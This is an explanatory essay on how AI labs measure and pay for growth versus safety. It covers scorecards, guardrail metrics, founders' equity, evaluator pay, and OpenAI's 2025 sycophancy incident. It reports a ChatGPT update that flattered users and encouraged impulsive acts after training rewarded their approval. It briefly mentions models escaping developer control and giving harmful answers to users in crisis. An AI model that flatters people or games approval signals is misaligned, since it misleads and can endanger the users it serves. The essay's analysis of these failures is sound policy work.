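# Can AI labs build internal metrics that reward safety instead of growth?

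## Measures, targets and pay: the basic ideas

Internal metrics are the numbers a company uses to judge its products, teams and managers. Managers compare them with targets and tie bonuses, promotions and budgets to the results. AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They have good measures of growth but much poorer measures of safety, which here means keeping their models from doing serious harm to users or anyone else. If people at a lab earn money and status mainly by making the company grow, the people deciding how to handle a safety problem are worse off if it delays a product. One possible remedy is to measure and reward safety too.

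### What growth means at a lab

A lab can grow in users, in use, in revenue or in valuation, and the four do not always move together.

OpenAI counts users by the week. Its chatbot, ChatGPT, had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relayed a Bloomberg report. Usage is how much users do with the models. It is often measured in tokens, which are pieces of text about four characters long.

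Even growth looks different depending on how it is defined. Revenue is often given as a "run rate", an estimate of a year's revenue from a short recent period, so a company that takes in $5 billion in one month has a run rate of $60 billion. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) gives run rates of reportedly more than $65 billion for Anthropic at the end of July and $40 billion for OpenAI, with the caveat that the two companies may not measure revenue the same way. Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic had actual revenue of $33.24 billion and a net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

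Valuation is what investors think the whole company is worth. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) gives the company's valuation as $730 billion before new investment. Anthropic's valuation reached $1.5 trillion when it first sold shares to the public in November, according to Combs's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026).

### From a goal to a measure

Suppose the board of a lab adopts the goal "release no model that causes serious harm". Before that goal can affect anyone's pay, somebody has to turn it into a measure, set a target, decide how much the measure weighs against others, attach a reward and check the figures. At any of these steps, the lab can end up rewarding something other than the goal. The wording is also unclear about how bad harm must be to count as "serious", and whether a model "causes" a fraud if a criminal used it to write the letters.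 A sales team and a safety team will probably answer differently, and whoever decides will determine much of the score.

A key performance indicator (KPI) is a measure that an organisation tracks to judge whether it is meeting a goal. The number of weekly users, for example, is a KPI for growth. Safety engineers divide their indicators into lagging and leading ones. A lagging indicator counts harm that has already happened, such as injuries at a factory. A leading indicator, such as the number of overdue alarm repairs, measures the state of the safeguards before harm happens. At an AI lab, a lagging indicator might be the number of confirmed cases in which a model helped someone commit a serious crime, and a leading indicator might be the share of planned safety tests still unfinished a week before launch.

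The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, advises chemical companies to set one leading and one lagging indicator for every important safeguard. HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006) lets the lagging indicator include events that hurt no one, such as near misses, if they exposed a failure in an important safeguard.

The usual problem at this link is that the measure tracks something other than the goal. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) gives an example from internet search. A company that wants a larger share of the search market might count queries. But if it makes its search engine worse, people have to search more often to find an answer, so the count goes up, at least until they leave for a competitor. Counting messages sent to a chatbot could mislead in the same way, since a poor first answer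 may lead people to ask more questions.

Public services have had the same problem. Bevan and Hood (2006) studied targets in English health care in *What's measured is what matters*, and pointed out that governing by targets assumes that the part of performance being measured can represent the whole. A companion article in the *BMJ*, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, sorted the available measures by quality. A few, such as waiting times, measured performance directly. A larger number, such as death rates, produced false alarms and also missed real problems. For much of clinical quality, there were no usable data. Most of what a lab would want to know about serious harm seems to fall into the last two groups.

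### Targets

A target is a level of the measure that people must reach, usually by a set date. Growth is easy to set targets for. OpenAI had hoped for a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025 and came close about seven months late, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). Anyone with access to the figures could see the progress and the delay.

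The natural safety target is zero serious incidents, but a lucky lab can meet it as easily as a careful one. A single honest report of an incident is also enough to miss it, which gives staff a reason not to look too hard. A target for a leading indicator, such as finishing 95 per cent of the planned tests before launch, avoids the problem of luck, but a team in a hurry can skip the 5 per cent that it expects the model to fail.

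Gaming a measure means raising it without improving what it is meant to measure, for example by leaving out the hard tests. The best-known statement of this danger is Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### Weights, scorecards and gates

Few managers are judged on a single measure. A balanced scorecard is a set of financial and non-financial measures that a company uses to judge a unit or a manager. An AI lab's scorecard might include revenue, service outages, staff turnover and unresolved safety findings. The weight of a measure is the share of the score or payment that depends on it. If a tenth of a bonus depends on safety findings, their weight is 10 per cent.

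Financial measures normally carry the most weight in executives' annual bonuses. *What Companies Reward*, a study by Hodgson and Jones for the business research group The Conference Board, looked at these bonuses at the large American companies in the S&P 500 index. Among companies that used both financial and non-financial measures and disclosed the weights, the typical split was about 70 per cent financial to 30 per cent non-financial. The 30 per cent covers all non-financial measures, including any for safety.

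A made-up case shows how such a split can affect a decision. The head of a product team at a lab can earn a bonus of up to $100,000, with $70,000 for growth, $10,000 for safety and $20,000 for other goals she will meet either way. Shortly before a launch, her team finds a serious flaw in the model. If she launches anyway, she earns the whole growth part but loses the safety part, which leaves her with $90,000. If she delays, growth reaches only half its target, so she earns half the growth part and all of the safety part, for a total of $65,000. Delay therefore costs her $25,000. If the other $20,000 stayed the same, safety would have to make up more than about $26,700 of the bonus for delay to pay her more. In general, the safe choice pays more only if the safety money it earns her exceeds the growth money it loses her.

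ESG-linked pay is executive pay that depends partly on environmental, social or governance targets. ShareCafe reported, for instance, that from 2021 Apple's board could adjust bonuses by up to 10 per cent for environmental performance. This kind of adjustment is called a "modifier" because the company calculates the bonus from other measures and then raises or lowers it. Hodgson and Jones warn against confusing a safety modifier with a plan that bases 30 per cent of the bonus on non-financial goals, though a company using either one could truthfully say that it links pay to such goals.

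A company can also make safety a gate instead of adding it to the other scores. A gate is a condition that people must meet before a launch or a payment can go ahead, however well the company scores on everything else. For example, a company might block a launch until the biological-weapons tests are complete, no matter how much revenue the launch would bring in. The pressure then shifts to the people who write the condition and those who decide whether the team has met it.

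Software companies use a milder device called a guardrail metric, a measure that must not get worse when they test a product change for its effect on a main goal. The test is usually an A/B test, in which the company shows the old version to one random group of users and the new version to another, then compares the results. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the practice at the music service Spotify. A change might aim to raise the minutes of music people play, with podcast minutes as the guardrail. Spotify's rule recommends the change only if at least one success metric improves and every guardrail holds. The company decides in advance the largest drop it would tolerate in a guardrail, and the guardrail holds only if the data rule out a drop that large. A test too small to rule it out fails the guardrail,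 so the burden of proof is on the people who want to release the change.

Guardrails can change a product as well as block it. Kohavi and Longbotham recount that when a team at Microsoft's search engine Bing added extra links to advertisements, revenue rose but measures of the users' experience fell. The team then showed fewer advertisements to make room for the links, which still brought in tens of millions of dollars a year with no net effect on users. But unlike a gate, which can set an absolute standard, a guardrail compares a new version with the product already on the market. If the current chatbot gives dangerous advice once in every thousand conversations, a new version that does the same will pass.

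### Rewards, with and without money

Salary is the reward least closely tied to measures, since it changes slowly and seldom depends on any one number. An annual bonus can follow the year's measures closely. Many technology companies, including AI labs, also include shares in pay, and these follow the company's valuation even if nobody sets a target. Xinhua reported that Anthropic sold its shares at $83 and that they opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading before falling to about $100. At that last price, 10,000 shares were worth about $170,000 more than at the sale price. Companies rarely offset this link to valuation in their long-term pay plans for executives. Hodgson and Jones found that these plans give nearly all the weight to financial performance and shareholder return.

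Promotion depends on a manager's judgement of someone's record, and a successful launch is easier to show than an accident that did not happen. Approval to launch is also an incentive, and may matter more than the bonus to a team that has spent a year on a model. This is partly why launch gates influence what teams do.

People also respond to metrics with no money attached. In 2026 a Meta employee built a leaderboard that ranked colleagues by the tokens they used with AI tools, with titles such as "Token Legend" as prizes. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that some staff kept AI agents running for hours to raise their totals, and that OpenAI also has an employee leaderboard. Amazon staff ran an internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a similar leaderboard. The company had told them that the figures would not count in performance reviews,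 but several feared that managers were watching anyway, according to *Financial Times* reporting cited in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026).

Neither case is a clean test of a measure that isn't tied to pay. Meta had told its staff that it would judge them on their "AI-driven impact", and it had just introduced larger bonuses for top performers. Still, a public ranking and a suspicion about the boss seem to have been enough to get people to waste computing power. A lab that puts growth figures on every screen and safety findings in a quarterly report is steering its staff towards growth, regardless of how it sets bonuses.

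### Checks

Somebody has to verify the figures, which is hardest when people have reason to make them look better. According to the *BMJ* article on the English NHS, once gaming has set in, neither the government nor the public can tell which of four situations explains why an organisation has met a target, and all is well in only one of them.

Amazon closed its leaderboard and announced that it had served its purpose of getting people to use AI. Employees told 404 Media they suspected it was closed because it was easy to cheat and encouraged waste. Some admitted cheating, including one who did so after managers complained that the employee was not using AI enough. High usage figures are consistent with both explanations. To choose between them, someone with access to the work and no stake in the answer would have to examine what the tokens were used for.

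### Frequent harms and rare catastrophes

How well a lab can measure safety depends on the kind of harm. Some harms to users are frequent, such as false medical advice, leaks of private information, and encouragement of someone in a mental crisis. A lab with a billion users can estimate how often these occur by examining a sample of conversations. If dangerous answers fall from 200 to 100 in samples of 100,000, the drop is very unlikely to be chance, and the lab finds out within weeks.

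A lab's record, however, is a poor guide to its risk of rare catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developers' control. If a careless lab has a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, its chance of getting through five years without one is 0.98⁵, or about 90 per cent. For a careful lab with an annual chance of 0.1 per cent, the figure is about 99.5 per cent. The careless lab is twenty times as dangerous, but after five years both labs will most likely have the same record of no catastrophes.

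The product head's calculation changes too. Suppose skipping a test raises this year's chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, and a catastrophe would cost her the $10,000 safety part of her bonus. Her expected loss from skipping the test is $100.

The chemical industry has long faced this problem. HSE warns that it is often pure chance whether a failed safeguard leads to a minor event or a disaster. It wants companies to rely more on leading indicators because these can give early warning, whereas counts of failures reveal a weakness only after something has gone wrong. Measures of frequent harms also cannot replace measures of rare ones. Hopkins (2009) stresses this point in discussing the Baker report on safety at the oil company BP. The report found that companies should not use indicators of personal safety, such as falls and cuts, to measure process safety, which concerns fires,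 explosions and leaks. Similarly, an AI lab could halve its model's rate of bad medical advice and learn almost nothing about whether the model would help a bioterrorist.

For catastrophes, a lab has to work mostly with leading indicators and near misses. Because catastrophes are so rare, nobody can confirm by waiting that a better score makes them less likely. The lab has to justify its indicators based on an understanding of how a catastrophe would happen.

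### Three tests for a safety measure

A safety measure should meet three conditions. First, it should track safety, so that a better score means less harm or a lower chance of it. A count of past catastrophes fails this test for most labs in most years. Second, it should count for enough to change a decision, such as the product head's choice between launching and waiting. A sound measure with a weight of 10 per cent may not. Third, it should still track safety when clever people with a launch deadline try to raise the score without making the product safer. They know how the lab calculates the score and may be the ones who report it.

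## What pay at AI labs rewards now

How much weight a safety measure would need depends on how much people at the labs already earn and what they are paid for. Anthropic has disclosed the most about pay. It filed an S-1 on October 26, 2026. US companies must file this registration statement before they first sell shares to the public, and it must include the pay of their top executives.

### Anthropic's founders

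Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela, its president, each received a salary of $654,167 in 2025, according to Gerut's *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (2026), which draws on the S-1. Since July 2026 each salary has been $1.4 million a year. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Amodei made US$18 million last year* (2026) puts their total pay for 2025 at $18 million for him and $16.4 million for her. Salary was about 4 per cent of the total for each of them.

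Most of the rest came as stock options and restricted stock units (RSUs). An option is the right to buy a share at a set price, so it gains value as the share price rises. An RSU is a promise of a share once the holder meets certain conditions. In 2026 Anthropic granted each of the Amodeis about 1.4 million more options and 2.9 million more RSUs. Gerut values these grants at about $505 million per person if the company is worth $2 trillion.

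The RSUs come with two conditions, neither of which concerns safety. Anthropic had to go public, and the Amodeis have to stay at the company while the shares arrive in quarterly instalments over several years. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that its initial public offering (IPO) had closed, so only the second condition remains. The board may consider safety when it sets the size of a grant, but the policy Gerut quotes from the S-1 is "internal parity", under which all seven cofounders get equal pay.

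Equal pay has some merit as a safety policy because no founder can earn more than the others by expanding one part of the business. But all seven gain when the share price rises, far more from their older holdings than from the new grants. Each owns between 231 million and 244 million shares. Each has pledged to give 80 per cent of their stock to philanthropy, though the pledges are not legally binding.

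Some of Anthropic's funding also rewards growth. One of the contracts published with the S-1 lets Google tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). Anthropic blacked out the targets. Even a founder with no interest in personal wealth would have reason to watch revenue, because the company needs the money to pay for computing power.

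### SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and Meta

The AI lab xAI is now a division of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX (PitchBook, 2026), so Musk's pay at SpaceX is also pay for running an AI lab. In the months before its IPO in June 2026, SpaceX gave him 1.3 billion restricted shares in two awards. Both depend on SpaceX's market value. One also depends on a human colony on Mars, and the other on data centres in space. Gerut estimates that the awards would be worth $650 billion to $700 billion if he meets every condition.

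None of these conditions concerns the safety of xAI's models, and data centres in space would presumably give those models more computing power. Still, the Mars colony condition shows that a board can make an enormous share award depend on something other than money, and a board could write in a safety condition the same way. It would be harder, though, to judge whether an executive had met a safety condition than whether there is a colony on Mars.

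OpenAI has published much less. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), it announced in June 2026 that it had filed an S-1 confidentially, so the terms of its executives' pay remain private. It relies heavily on shares to pay its staff. Muppidi and Mascarenhas reported in *AI Investors’ Dilution Dilemma; Dueling Open Letters for Maguire* that its stock-based pay came to $4.4 billion in one year, apparently 2024, more than five times the previous year's figure. That total doesn't show what staff had to do to earn the shares.

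Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are publicly traded and must disclose their top executives' pay, but neither seems to have published how it sets bonuses for its AI teams. Meta announced that it would judge staff on their "AI-driven impact", which suggests that using AI counts but doesn't show whether safety does. Both companies' share prices also depend heavily on advertising, so an AI researcher's wealth there probably depends less on the success of any one model than it would at Anthropic.

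Even Anthropic's disclosures cover pay only near the top of the company. Only two of its seven cofounders appear in the pay tables, because the company does not count the other five as executive officers. The tables also leave out the heads of product teams and the people who test models for dangerous abilities, whose incentives may matter just as much on the day of a launch.

### A founder's stake against a safety bonus

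Suppose Anthropic's board offered a founder a bonus of $1.4 million, equal to the founder's whole salary, if the company met its safety targets for the year. Gerut estimates that a founder's stake is worth about $21 billion when the company is worth $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, a rise of about 0.6 cents in the share price would add as much to the founder's wealth as the bonus, and a 1 per cent move would change the stake's value by $210 million, which is 150 times the bonus.

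Anthropic's share price can move much more than that in a day. On November 30 it rose about 16 per cent to $106.45, after touching $73.85 the week before, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). A founder with 231 million shares gained roughly $3.4 billion that day.

A founder who honours the pledge to give away 80 per cent of the stake still gains $42 million from a 1 per cent rise, or 30 times the bonus. The other $168 million goes to causes the founder has chosen, which gives the founder another reason to want the rise.

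People with $21 billion may not care much about another $210 million, and Anthropic's founders may well put safety ahead of either sum. But if they are indifferent to $210 million, they are surely indifferent to $1.4 million, so a cash bonus of any ordinary size is the wrong tool for a founder. The safety measure would have to affect their shares or set a condition that no amount of growth can satisfy.

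A safety bonus could matter more to employees lower down the company. Anthropic has advertised base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, according to Fore's *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (2026). If one of them owns 10,000 shares at $100 each, a $50,000 safety bonus is worth as much as a 5 per cent rise in the share price. That could plausibly affect how carefully the engineer works. The same bonus would have less effect on someone who joined early. Fore reports that about 400 current and former SpaceX employees saw their stakes pass $100 million when the company went public, and for them a 1 per cent move in the share price is worth at least $1 million.

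### Does equity already reward safety?

Some people would argue that safety bonuses are unnecessary because a disaster would ruin the company, so anyone who owns a large part of it already has a strong reason to prevent one. This argument has some merit. Skipping a test cost the product head in the earlier example an expected $100. For a founder with $21 billion in shares, an extra one-percentage-point chance of losing everything is an expected loss of $210 million, far more than any plausible bonus.

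But a share price reflects only the harm that reaches shareholders. For example, a hypothetical lab worth $1.5 trillion could launch a model that would raise its value by 3 per cent, or $45 billion. The launch has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that would destroy the company and do $10 trillion of damage to everyone else. The shareholders' expected loss from the disaster is about $15 billion, so their expected net gain from the launch is about $30 billion. The expected damage to outsiders is $100 billion. On average, a founder who owns 1.4 per cent of the lab would gain about $420 million from the launch, even though it would leave the world as a whole $70 billion worse off.

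Anthropic's legal form partly addresses this problem. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose. That gives the directors a reason to refuse the launch, though it doesn't change what the founder's shares would gain from it.

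A court could also order the lab to pay for the damage, but the company cannot pay out more than it has, and under limited liability its shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion in October. The IPO and a private share sale then brought in about $119.5 billion before expenses, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Together, these sums would cover about 2.5 per cent of $10 trillion in damage.

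Once a disaster is bad enough to wipe out the company, shareholders lose no more money if it is ten times worse. Equity is therefore a poor incentive to prevent the disasters that people worry about most. A founder would still have a strong reason to prevent a catastrophe that might kill them, but that reason doesn't come from owning shares.

Owners can also sell before the harm appears. Executives must file a notice when they trade their own company's shares. *Form 4* (Rao, 2026), a notice from Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, reports that on November 27, eight days after trading began, he used options to buy 830,000 shares at about $1.30 each and sold them for about $75 million. Such sales are ordinary after an IPO, and he still has shares, RSUs and options covering more than 14 million shares, so a disaster at Anthropic would cost him a great deal. But a later fall in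 the share price would not reduce the $75 million. His options vest, or become his to use, month by month as long as he stays at the company, while a model's dangers might take years to show.

A lab's share price reflects only what investors know. A serious flaw doesn't affect the price while the lab keeps it secret, but the price may well fall if the lab announces the flaw and delays the model. An employee who plans to sell shares next month is therefore better off if the announcement comes after the sale.

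Competition adds to the problem because a lab that delays a launch takes all the losses from the delay, but much of the danger remains if a rival releases a similar model anyway. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as a statement that Anthropic will not slow down alone, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it can build AI that improves itself. He also thinks the filing understates how much Anthropic would be willing to give up for safety. Companies write an S-1 for investors, so this one may not be the best guide to what the founders would do under pressure, but it is what investors had to rely on when they bought the shares.

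In June 2026, the Anthropic Institute recommended that the world keep open the option to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that Anthropic's valuation assumes that development never stops. If so, the people at Anthropic who would have to agree to a pause are among those who would lose the most from it.

#### Can safety pay for itself?

A better version of the argument from equity is that safety helps a lab grow. A bank that lets a model handle its accounts wants one that does not leak data or delete files, and may pay more for it. Researchers who worry about AI may accept less money to work at a careful lab. If enough customers and staff behave this way, the careful lab grows faster and its share price rises because of its care.

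This is most convincing for frequent harms that fall on the customer. A retailer will notice if a model keeps giving its shoppers false information, and can switch to another. It can't tell from its own use whether the same model would help a stranger build a biological weapon, and it would suffer very little of the harm if the model did. Rijo notes that the S-1 includes case studies of customers such as Walmart, PayPal and Salesforce, but we can't tell from a list of big customers how many of them chose Anthropic for its safety.

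Safety doesn't always pay, either. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* credits Anthropic with paying "a real and continuing price" for one of its safety positions in the spring of 2026. This is evidence that the company will sometimes put safety before money, but also that the two can conflict, which is when incentives matter.

Anthropic seems to doubt that everyone who wants to work there will put safety first. Its interviewers reportedly ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. Fore, citing Axios, links the question to Dario Amodei's reported concern that AI workers are putting money ahead of the mission. One candidate admitted to answering that they would not be happy. Others may be less frank, because the right answer is obvious and easy to prepare, and some candidates reportedly spend more than $4,000 on coaching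 for the company's interviews.

### Paying risk evaluators in cash

A narrower proposal is to pay a lab's risk evaluators in cash and leave most other employees' shares alone. Risk evaluators test whether a model is dangerous and advise on whether to release it, and they seem to receive shares like everyone else. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) gives a price of $119.68 for December 3, which makes 20,000 Anthropic shares worth about $2.4 million. If an evaluator with that many shares stops a launch with her warning and the shares fall by 10 per cent, she loses about $240,000 for doing her job well, but she would lose nothing if she held the same amount in cash.

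Anthropic already accepts that the trustees who elect most of its board should have no financial stake in the company, and its S-1 describes them as "financially disinterested". Extending this principle to evaluators by paying them in cash instead of shares would be cheap. If a lab has 100 evaluators and gives each $600,000 a year in shares, replacing the shares with cash would cost $60 million a year. OpenAI's stock-based pay in the year that Muppidi and Mascarenhas describe was more than 70 times that amount.

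One objection is that owning shares makes an evaluator more believable. When she calls for a delay that will cost her $240,000, her colleagues know that she means it. They may also listen more readily to someone paid on the same terms as they are than to someone they see as an outsider from the AI safety movement. The obvious reply is that a lab should act on the test results, preferably by a rule it set in advance, regardless of what the evaluator stands to lose. Not all labs work that well, and in a badly run one her sacrifice might help. But the financial loss that makes her warning more convincing can also lead her to talk herself out of giving it.

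Paying evaluators in cash instead of shares should help if they soften their findings because they have money at stake. It will change little if they already speak plainly and executives overrule them, since the executive who hears the warning may own $21 billion in shares. The labs have published too little about their internal disputes for outsiders to know which problem is more common.

Paying evaluators in cash instead of shares also has practical difficulties. The lab has to decide who counts as an evaluator, and the people with most influence over a launch may have other titles. A researcher who moves into evaluation may already hold years of shares, which she would have to sell or exchange for something unrelated to the company. Even if she were paid in cash, she would still want to keep her job and stay on good terms with colleagues whose savings depend on the launch. If shares keep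 making those colleagues rich, the lab may have to offer its best evaluators much more cash to stop them from moving to other teams.

Some people would go further and take shares away from all technical and policy staff, which would remove the conflict of interest for many more of the people who might notice a problem. This would also cost far more, and a lab that did it alone could lose staff to rivals that still offered shares. Another idea is to offer shares that pay out only if advanced AI turns out to be safe and hugely beneficial, though someone would have to judge when that had happened. Another proposal would have evaluators work unpaid until events proved them right, and then collect a huge prize. Few people could afford to take such a job, and an evaluator who persuaded a lab to cancel a dangerous launch might never be able to prove she was right.

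## User-growth metrics and safety checks in product launches

An evaluator who owns no shares in the company can still lose the argument over a launch, because the people who want to launch usually have better data. This happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when some testers felt something was wrong with a ChatGPT update but the user data looked good.

### How a company decides on a change

Suppose a lab wants to release a friendlier version of its chatbot. Engineers build several candidates and test them offline by grading their answers to prepared questions. The best candidate goes into an A/B test, in which one million randomly chosen users get the new version for a week while another million keep the old one. The team has already chosen a main metric, the share of users who come back each day, and some guardrail metrics, including the rate of harmful answers. After the test, product managers,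 engineers, data analysts and safety staff meet to decide whether everyone should get the new version.

Suppose 40 per cent of users return each day with the old version and 40.4 per cent with the new one. In groups this large, chance alone would produce a gap this big less than once in a million tests. If the chatbot has 800 million users, the change means about 3.2 million more people return each day.

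Harm is much harder to detect than growth in use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15 per cent of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. In a test with one million users in each group, that would be 1,500 people per group. If the old version gives 2 per cent of them a harmful answer and the new version 3 per cent, the counts are 30 and 45. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in twelve, so most analysts would not call it statistically significant. The people deciding on the launch would hear that use has clearly risen and that harm shows no significant change. Across 800 million users, however, the new version would give harmful answers to 12,000 more people in a suicidal crisis every week.

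Spotify's rule for guardrails would stop this launch because the data can't rule out a serious rise in harm, but it would also stop most safe launches. Suppose the lab wants to rule out a rise of more than a tenth in harmful answers. Even if the new version were exactly as safe as the old one, the lab would need about 41 million users in each group, and so would have to try an unproven model on 41 million people, to have an 80 per cent chance of ruling out such a rise within a week.

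For rare harms, a lab has to rely on offline tests and on the judgement of people who have spent time with the model. The tests only cover harms that someone has thought of, and a tester's unease is hard to quantify. Everyone at a launch meeting can work out how many users the lab would lose by waiting two weeks, but the person asking for the delay often can't say what harm it would prevent.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

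On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI published two accounts of what had gone wrong. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained how the company had trained the model, tested it and decided to launch.

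Part of the problem arose in training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several weighted "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct or safe, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked good by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

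The update then went through four kinds of review. Offline tests of its abilities and behaviour looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tested for false statements and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a release. In the A/B test, the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Only the hands-on testers raised doubts, and none of them formally flagged sycophancy. Some expert testers were more concerned about tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

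OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. Its rival Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. These findings come from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

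Their reporting makes the conflict look sharper than OpenAI's accounts do. The winning candidate, which staff called HH, stood out in the A/B test partly because users were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH prolonged conversations and praised users too readily, and staff set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI launched HH anyway. It said it did so because of the positive signals from users, and that this was "the wrong call".

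The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, says that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release, and notes that models often seem odd and that relying on a feeling seems risky. A lab that stopped whenever a tester felt uneasy might never release anything. But this update was routine, and users already had a working model. OpenAI could have spent a week or two turning the testers' complaint into a test, which would have slightly delayed the gain in daily use.

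Users complained immediately. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, GG, which took about a day. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. Guardrails don't reliably catch this kind of drift, because if a company lets each update make a harm 5 per cent more common, five updates can make it 28 per cent more common without failing a check.

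OpenAI promised to start treating behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It would accept imperfect measures or testers' judgement as evidence of these problems. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy.

### Daily users and users in distress

OpenAI continued to set growth targets. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had introduced regular tracking of use in early 2023. He described this as controversial at a company that had cared more about impressive research. In October 2025, he declared a "Code Orange" to all staff. According to four employees cited by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that the company was facing the greatest competitive pressure in its history and that the newer, safer model was not connecting with users. An attached memo included a goal of raising daily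 active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

OpenAI replies that it wants "healthy engagement" and tracks whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are some evidence of usefulness, since few people keep using a tool that never helps them, but they include both the student who finds the chatbot useful and the lonely person who can't stop talking to it. A month-long study of 981 participants by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused this, because unhappy people may talk to chatbots more, but either way a rise in use is poor evidence that users are doing well.

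The same month, OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users show signs of distress. Of 800 million weekly users, about 0.15 per cent (1.2 million people) showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.07 per cent (560,000) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent (1.2 million) showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people fall into more than one group. ChatGPT did not necessarily harm them, and OpenAI warns that small changes in method can shift the estimates a lot.

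OpenAI also measured how often its model gave acceptable answers in difficult test conversations. The table gives the results from the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

| Test | August 2025 model | October 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of psychosis, mania or delusion | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm, stated intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm, requests for instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

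The two largest gains are on tests that did not exist when the August model launched. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly, so a low first score was almost guaranteed and the size of the improvement is hard to interpret. Clinicians whom OpenAI asked to compare the October model with GPT-4o found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesired answers. That is still a large improvement, though the clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future models.

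### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

OpenAI kept its commitment to test. By February 2026, it was developing tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). By then, a California court had grouped several lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health into one proceeding. OpenAI responded that the cases were complex and that people should reserve judgement until the facts emerged in court.

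In August 2026, OpenAI launched a new version of a model called GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, although it had done worse than the model it replaced on one of the new tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, shows that the score for conversations about self-harm fell from 0.967 to 0.901. This means the share of unacceptable answers tripled, from 3.3 to 9.9 per cent, in conversations with simulated users that OpenAI had designed to be difficult. The company acknowledged that the decline in the score was statistically significant. It launched the model because tests with real users had shown no increase in undesirable answers, and it promised to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

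This resembles the reasoning of April 2025, when good results from users also outweighed a warning from another source. The online evidence was better this time because OpenAI counted bad answers instead of approval. The new model also scored higher than the version ChatGPT used in May 2026, which got 0.852. But although OpenAI saw no increase in bad answers, it gave no sample size, so readers can't tell whether the test was large enough to detect one. In the made-up test with a million users in each group, a tripling of harmful answers from 30 to 90 would be obvious. With 50,000 users in each group, the expected counts would be 1.5 and 4.5, and the company could easily miss the difference.

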